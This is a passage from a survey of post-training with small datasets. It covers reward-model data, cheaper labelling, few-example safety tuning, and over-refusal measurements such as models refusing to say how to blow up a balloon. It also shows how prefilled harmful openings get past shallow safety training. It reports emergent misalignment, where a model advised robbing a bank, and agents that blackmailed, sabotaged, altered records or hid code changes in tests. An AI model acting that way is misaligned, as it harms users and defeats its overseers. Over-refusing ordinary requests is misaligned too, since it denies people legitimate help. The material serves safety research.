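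HelpSteer2 produced a much better reward model than older human-labelled datasets had. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, Llama 3 70B reached 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. The same base model reached 79.1% with Open Assistant, 73.9% with HH-RLHF and 66.1% with the first HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. Although HelpSteer2 is less than a tenth the size of HH-RLHF, it contains responses from newer and stronger models, so better labels may explain only part of its lead.

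*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons of the same responses. Three to five annotators chose the better response and rated it slightly better, better or much better. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements most and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Data | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
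| All comparisons | 0.489 |
| Three closest opinions per pair, without widely disputed pairs | 0.843 |
| Also without pairs that averaged out to a tie | 0.878 |

Much of this rise is automatic, because removing dissenting opinions increases agreement even when the dissenters were right. The final figure covers only the 7,118 pairs that remained after cleaning, so it is weak evidence of how consistent the annotators were.

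Asking how much better a response is proved worthwhile. The researchers multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, m, which runs from 1 to 3:

loss = −m log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

This raised the RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7% and required one extra choice per comparison. Combining the comparisons with the earlier helpfulness ratings and extrapolating the trained weights slightly raised the score to 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 models in October 2024.

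A model trained to write out an annotator's reasons before its verdict scored lower on RewardBench (88.1%) than one trained on the verdict alone (90.0%). Ye and Benton had found that written assessments made a grader more robust, but they tested the grader on fresh responses from a model in training, which RewardBench does not include.

### Larger successors and where they stand

The next version, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is four times as large, with 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators, and relies on specialists. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience as a software engineer for programming questions, and fluency for questions in other languages. Annotator agreement after cleaning was 0.890. Reward models trained on the data reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the previous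 best.

The researchers had dropped RewardBench because the best models already exceeded 95% and some of its items contained clues to the answer. In its maths items, for example, the correct and incorrect solutions present their final answers in different formats. HelpSteer2's results on that test are therefore weaker evidence of its value today.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* is a newer paper that compares about 40 public datasets by training one reward model on each, using the same method, and averaging each model's scores on seven benchmarks. The last column shows how accurately each model predicts votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models.

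| Training data | Average | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2% | 65.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | 61.7% | 69.4% |
| UltraFeedback (AI labels) | 68.8% | 64.4% |
| Preference mixture for OLMo 2 1B | 69.4% | 63.1% |
| All the datasets combined | 68.9% | 65.5% |

HelpSteer3 came within about a point of the best dataset, while HelpSteer2 was almost six points behind it. AI-labelled data had some advantage because most of the benchmarks also use automatic labels. The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes was the best at predicting other Chatbot Arena votes, but had one of the weaker average scores. A team should therefore recruit annotators who resemble its users, and test the reward model on their choices as well as on public benchmarks.

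Two months after HelpSteer3 set its records, the largest Skywork model (8 billion parameters) beat them with 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench. It learned from 26 million preference pairs, of which people had checked fewer than 500,000.

### What annotators have in front of them

The same study measured how much human checking improved a reward model that started at 71.0%. The same annotators worked on three similar sets of pairs under different conditions:

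| What annotators could use | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No human checking | 71.0% |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4% |
| Also AI-written notes on the request and how to judge it | 72.1% |
| Also web search and AI assistants, under a strict protocol | 74.2% |

The first gain is too small to be meaningful, because reward models trained on the three unchecked sets already differed by up to 0.6 points. In a related test, filtering by AI alone added only 0.1 points. Unaided people therefore improved the data little more than AI did, but people with good tools improved it much more. The annotators made the final decision, and the protocol required them to look up factual claims. NVIDIA, by contrast, prohibited AI tools for HelpSteer3. The two projects do not show which policy works better for questions of taste.

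### Sending only some pairs to people

Routing divides labelling between people and AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used human labels to guide its judge models. In each round, the researchers found verified pairs that the current reward model ranked wrongly or with little confidence, and retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs for each. The judge models then labelled these, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples in the prompt. After eight rounds the reward model scored 83.0%, against 74.5% for a version without human guidance. But the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

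Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used far fewer human labels. Their method looks for AI labels that are probably wrong:

1. GPT-4o labels the pairs in a random quarter of the dataset.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and rank the pairs by how strongly its scores support the label.
3. They automatically reverse the labels that the scores contradict most strongly. People label the doubtful pairs ranked just above those.
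4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with strong support. Then they return to the ranking.
5. The final reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO.

Humans supplied 6% of the labels for HH-RLHF (about 9,700) and 7% for a summarization dataset (about 6,500). Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained 3-billion-parameter models with their SFT versions. The random baseline used the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs and AI labels on the rest.

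| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with random pairs sent to people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with chosen pairs sent to people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing which pairs to send to human annotators worked clearly better than random selection on HH-RLHF, and somewhat better on summarization, where AI labels alone came within a point of human ones. The method also repeated the human labels and discarded doubtful AI labels. In a version that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds raised the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7% with these two steps, but only to 75.8% without them.

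The "human" labels in this experiment were also unusually consistent. Xu and colleagues took them from the existing datasets, trained a reward model on all of them, and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summarization data. Every label then matched a reward model's prediction, which makes it easier for another reward model to learn the pattern from a small sample. With the original human labels, the fully labelled HH-RLHF data gave a win rate of only 51.0%.

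The saving of more than 90% therefore comes from something close to a simulation. Real annotators would be least consistent on the doubtful pairs that this method sends them. A team that tries it should also have people label a few hundred random pairs to measure the AI's error rate.

### What developers of released models use

Most general assistants learn from far more data than a small team could label. According to *HelpSteer2*, Meta disclosed using more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, and 10 million samples for the supervised fine-tuning and preference modelling of Llama 3. Ivison and colleagues say the instruction datasets used in practice contain from 300,000 to millions of examples.

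Such totals are a poor measure of human effort because AI now supplies many of the labels. For example, human comparisons for Tülu 3's 271,000 prompts would have cost about $350,000 at $1.30 each, compared with about $10,000 for GPT-4o's scores. When AI labels are this cheap, developers have little reason to test whether a tenth as many would be enough.

Some released models also relied on small human datasets for one stage of training. NVIDIA trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, using the reward model from *HelpSteer2-Preference*. In October 2024 the resulting model ranked first on Arena Hard with a score of 85.0. Fewer than 11,000 pairs were thus enough to train a reward model that could improve a strong assistant, but the result also depended on Meta's earlier post-training of the Llama model NVIDIA started from.

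A developer's choice of a large dataset is weak evidence that a small one would fail. General assistants have to handle many languages and subjects, unlike a model built for a single purpose. Few developers train the same model on several amounts of data and publish all the results, which would show how much was necessary. *Skywork-Reward-V2* is a partial exception. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs barely improved the reward model, while 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model. But 290,000 pairs is still far more than a budget of a few thousand labels allows.

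Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data, even though these companies had the strongest models. This suggests that expert labels add something the companies cannot get from AI, but they have not published how many labels they buy or how much each thousand improves a model.

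## Safety and robustness tests of models trained on little data

A model trained on a small dataset can handle most requests well and still respond unsafely to malicious ones. Zhou and colleagues ran an early test of this on LIMA, which had only 13 training examples that taught it to refuse. They read its answers to 30 sensitive prompts and judged 24 of them (80%) safe. Four of the six unsafe answers were responses to the ten prompts with malicious intent.

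LIMA refused to give a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to answer unsafely when a prompt only hinted at a harmful purpose. The sample is so small that six safe answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. The effect of the 13 examples is unknown because Zhou and colleagues did not train a version without them.

### A few hundred safety examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general examples from Alpaca. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses, and the researchers checked them by hand. Trained on the general examples alone, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. According to a reward model trained to score harm, adding 100 safety examples made responses safer, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much safer. Scores on three standard benchmarks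 barely changed. At $5 each, 500 human-written responses would cost $2,500.

The model with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds. The prompts came from an early version of XSTest, now a common test of over-refusal. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on safety examples phrased as instructions.

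Part of the over-refusal seems to come from how the examples are written. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. They split each safe response into a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reasons for it, then rearranged the parts. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with requests from two harmful and two harmless test sets.

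| Safety responses in training | Harmful: AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct | Harmless: XSTest / OKTest |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 2% / 2% | 39% / 41% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% / 2% | 48% / 44% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 2% / 4% | 60% / 54% |
| Reasons only | 2% / 6% | 71% / 60% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 4% / 5% | 80% / 72% |

After training on the usual format, the model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Kim and Kim argue that it had tied the stock refusal to surface features such as the words "blow up". Reasons for refusing that name the act give the model something better to learn from. The change makes models slightly less safe. The effect was larger for Mistral-7B, whose compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 0% to 8% with the version that names the act. The change is still an easy improvement, since it takes some editing and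 no new examples.

### Ten examples and a reasoning model

Training a model to refuse takes very little data. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, a small model from the s1 project, on three safety datasets and on ten examples from each. The safety score is an average over three benchmarks, and the reasoning score is an average over four tests of maths, science and general knowledge.

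| Safety data | Examples | Safe responses | Harmless XSTest prompts not refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 100% | 57.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 51.8% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 49.8% | 18.5% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 30.2% | – |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 49.2% | 40.7% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 43.8% | – |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 81.2% | 21.1% |

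Training on ten examples taught the model to refuse, but not to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The ten examples contained only harmful requests. R1-ACT's full dataset did best on XSTest, probably because it includes harmless requests and teaches the model to assess each request before answering. But in *R1-ACT* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, compliance with harmless requests ranged from 47% to 88% depending on the model trained.

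*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a better balance, with over-refusal of 6.7% after training on 1,000 safety examples with improved reasoning. Models trained on STAR-1's 1,000 examples refused 34% of harmless prompts, and those trained on a set of 15,000 refused 36%. But the paper's harmless training data used 100 prompts from XSTest, the benchmark that measured over-refusal, so 6.7% is probably too low.

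The losses in reasoning are harder to accept, and Xie and colleagues attribute them to the source of the examples, which other models had written. When s1.1-7B rewrote the DirectRefusal examples in its own words, its reasoning score after training was 48.7% instead of 18.5%, and its safety score was still 96.3%. This agrees with the earlier experiments on forgetting, where SFT on unfamiliar text did the most damage. A team that trains a reasoning model on safety examples should therefore retest the model's reasoning, even if it uses only a few hundred examples.

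Implied harm remains difficult, as it was for LIMA. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model responded safely every time when the harmful aim was explicit, but less reliably when they had to infer it from scattered pieces. They also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 1.6%.

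### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acts mainly on how a response begins, which may explain why ten examples can change a model's refusals so much. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, responded harmfully 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining had already taught the model how to continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach it the opening.

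The researchers also compared the aligned and base models token by token on harmful text. The two differed most over the first few tokens, much as Lin and colleagues had found for ordinary answers. The weakness is clear from the way probabilities multiply:

P(harmful response) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose training cuts the first factor from 50% to 0.1% and leaves the second at 90%. The model now responds harmfully to about one in 1,100 requests, but a response that starts badly still continues that way 90% of the time. Ordinary training data rarely corrects this. People do not write demonstrations that begin harmfully and then refuse, and in RLHF a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful response that can be penalized.

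*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for both SFT and DPO. Under its assumptions, each update leaves the model close to the base model at later positions, which keeps the next update small there too. These results do not mean that safety is merely a filter on top of an unchanged model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers have located refusal components only in particular models and settings, and that refusal is only one part of safety.

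Qi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first trained the model on 256 "recovery" examples, half of which placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, to teach the model to stop partway through such an answer. They mixed these with ordinary requests answered by the original model, to preserve its normal behaviour. When a response already began with 5 to 40 harmful tokens, the original model continued harmfully 42% to 57% of the time and the retrained model 3% to 5%. Retraining lowered the model's win rate on ordinary requests from 51.8% to 49.5%. Some other attacks still worked in nearly a fifth of cases.

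The second remedy protects a model during later fine-tuning. A small amount of further training on harmful data can undo safety training, and even harmless data can weaken it. The researchers multiplied each token's update by a weight:

weight = 2σ( β_t [ log π_aligned(y_t) − log π(y_t) ] )

Here y_t is the token at position t, π_aligned is the model before fine-tuning, and π is the model in training. At the start of training the two models agree, so the weight is 1. Once training has made a token 2.7 times as likely, the weight drops to 0.24 at positions two to five, where β_t is 2, but only to 0.95 from position six onwards, where β_t is 0.1. The opening tokens therefore stay close to the original model's, while later tokens can change.

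Ordinary fine-tuning on a dialogue-summarization dataset raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4%. Fine-tuning with the weights raised it to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. On school maths, accuracy was 37.4% with the weights and 41.7% without them. Gemma's chat model became only slightly less safe with either method, so the risk varies by model. A team that fine-tunes a released assistant on its own harmless demonstrations should run the same safety test before and after.

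Later remedies aim to keep the model safe further into its response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and measured the suppression of unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 as 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses the model's existing ability to recognize harmful text. When the researchers inserted, partway through a response, the marker that opens an assistant's turn, the model's internal state clearly separated harmful text from harmless text, and the separation was clearer in longer responses.

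### Narrow bad examples with broad effects

A small set of training examples can make a model's behavior worse as well as better. In an experiment first reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, so checking data by eye may miss the more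 harmful examples.

To find the cause, the researchers decomposed the model's internal activity into about two million features and looked for those that had become more active. The most influential feature usually responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the damaged models behave better. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that playing a bad one is an easy way to produce bad car advice but also brings out that character's other habits.

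With the total fixed at 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only once 75% of the code was insecure. The "toxic" feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the behavioural test still detected no misalignment. These shares are not comparable to error rates in preference labels, because a mistaken preference between two decent answers is much less harmful than a demonstration of dangerous advice.

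Repairing the model also took little data. Training the insecure-code model on 120 correct coding examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and the same number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some behaviours did not fully return to normal. The model repaired with health answers was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with coding examples, so a repair works best with data from the field that caused the problem.

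In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), deleting 20% of the harmful examples lowered the misalignment rate by 5 points or raised it by 10, depending on which ones were deleted. The most influential examples also differed between model families and sizes, so a list of examples to delete made with one model may not help another.

Newer models may be less susceptible, though the evidence is mixed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on unrelated prompts. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate after, the shift is

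Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 40% to 70% counts as a shift of 0.5 because it is half of the worst possible change. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two models are the newest, and size made no clear difference. But the researchers suspect that their training method, which adds a small set of weights, reached less of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Gemma-4-31B still had a shift of 0.425 in deception. Each figure comes from one training run per dataset, and models did the grading.

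A quick test can miss such changes. The eight questions that most studies use gave an average score of zero for insecure code across the eight models, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. A team worried about a particular behaviour needs to test for it specifically.

### Reward models with too few comparisons

Preference data can lead a model astray without containing a single bad example, if there is too little of it to fit a good reward model. The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A large reward model took the place of people and labelled comparisons, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers optimized responses against the smaller ones. When they picked the best of many responses, the large model's score followed

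R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The score rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls, while the small reward model's own score keeps rising. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. More comparisons raised the scores and reduced the later decline.

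Choosing responses by an imperfect score explains part of the problem. Suppose the true quality of responses and the reward model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses will, on average, score about 2.5 above the mean, but its true quality will be only 1.25 above the mean. If training on fewer labels doubles the size of the errors, the score rises to 3.9 above the mean while the true quality falls to 0.8 above it.

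In this simple case the responses still improve. They get worse when optimization finds responses unlike any that people labelled, where the errors can be very large. This may have happened with the empty answers in Oh and colleagues' experiments.

The threshold of 2,000 labels is only a rough guide. Training on the small HelpSteer2 dataset produced a strong reward model, partly because it started from a far more capable model than those available in 2022. A team with 2,000 labels should probably use them to adapt or test an existing reward model rather than train one from scratch.

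### Rare cases and minority views

Errors are most likely in situations with the fewest labels. If a situation makes up 1% of prompts, 2,000 randomly chosen labels will include about 20 on it, usually between 11 and 29. If all 20 address the same question and annotators are right 75% of the time, the majority will be right 99% of the time. But a rare situation usually raises more than one question. If the 20 labels are split evenly among five questions, the right answer to each wins a clear majority only 74% of the time. For a situation that makes up 0.1% of prompts, the expected number of labels is two, and there is a 14% chance of none.

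Random test sets also contain few examples of rare cases. A random set of 300 prompts, the number in LIMA's human study, contains about three on the case that makes up 1% of prompts. A model that fails on a fifth of such prompts has a 51% chance of passing all three. The overall win rate would not reveal the problem either, since failing every such prompt would lower it by at most one percentage point. The remedy is to look for these prompts deliberately. At $1.30 each, 200 labels on the rare case cost $260 and leave 1,800 labels for everything else, though cases that need a doctor or a lawyer will cost more.

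Minority views face a different problem, because combining labels can hide them. Suppose 20% of annotators consistently prefer detailed answers and the rest prefer short ones:

| How the team records labels | Share of labels favouring detail |
|---|---|
| One annotator per pair | 20% |
| Majority of three | 10% |
| Three annotators, unanimous pairs only | 1.5% |

Filtering data for agreement therefore removes minority views along with mistakes. Training then exaggerates the remaining split. If 80% of labels prefer one of two styles that start out equally likely, the ideal RLHF solution favors that style by 4^(1/β) to 1. At β = 0.1 that is about a million to one, so the minority's style would practically disappear. Real training stops well short of this, but it also shifts the odds toward the majority's style.

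Some disagreement between annotators is noise. A team can check for this by showing them some of the same pairs again a week later, since annotators who hold a view will mostly repeat their choice. Repeating 100 comparisons costs $130. If the disagreement is stable, the team can let users choose a style or have the model ask which one they want.

### Small datasets that improved conduct in unfamiliar settings

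Safety results so far suggest that small datasets teach narrow habits. The best evidence against this is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied an AI agent that could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of test runs.

The first attempt used about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant faced similar temptations and resisted. The rate fell only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting lowered it to about 3%, and expanding that dataset to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

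A much smaller dataset performed equally well, with 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant uses no tools and is never tempted itself, so the examples are quite unlike the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment than models trained on the test-like data. Response quality was decisive, since a model had revised each response against a written description of Claude's intended character, and without that revision the rate was 19%.

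Three million tokens is four times the size of LIMA's training set, and no person wrote the individual responses. Human effort went into writing the principles and designing the process. A small team could do this on a modest scale, but it could not reproduce the starting point, a frontier model already extensively trained. The result fits Kim and Kim's finding, with 256 examples, that a model learns more from reasons than from refusals.

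Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover only a few scenarios and that most experiments used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. In later case studies of simulated deployments, Anthropic described agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human proxy. A low blackmail rate is weak evidence about such failures, so a team that deploys an agent needs to test it in scenarios drawn from the agent's own work.
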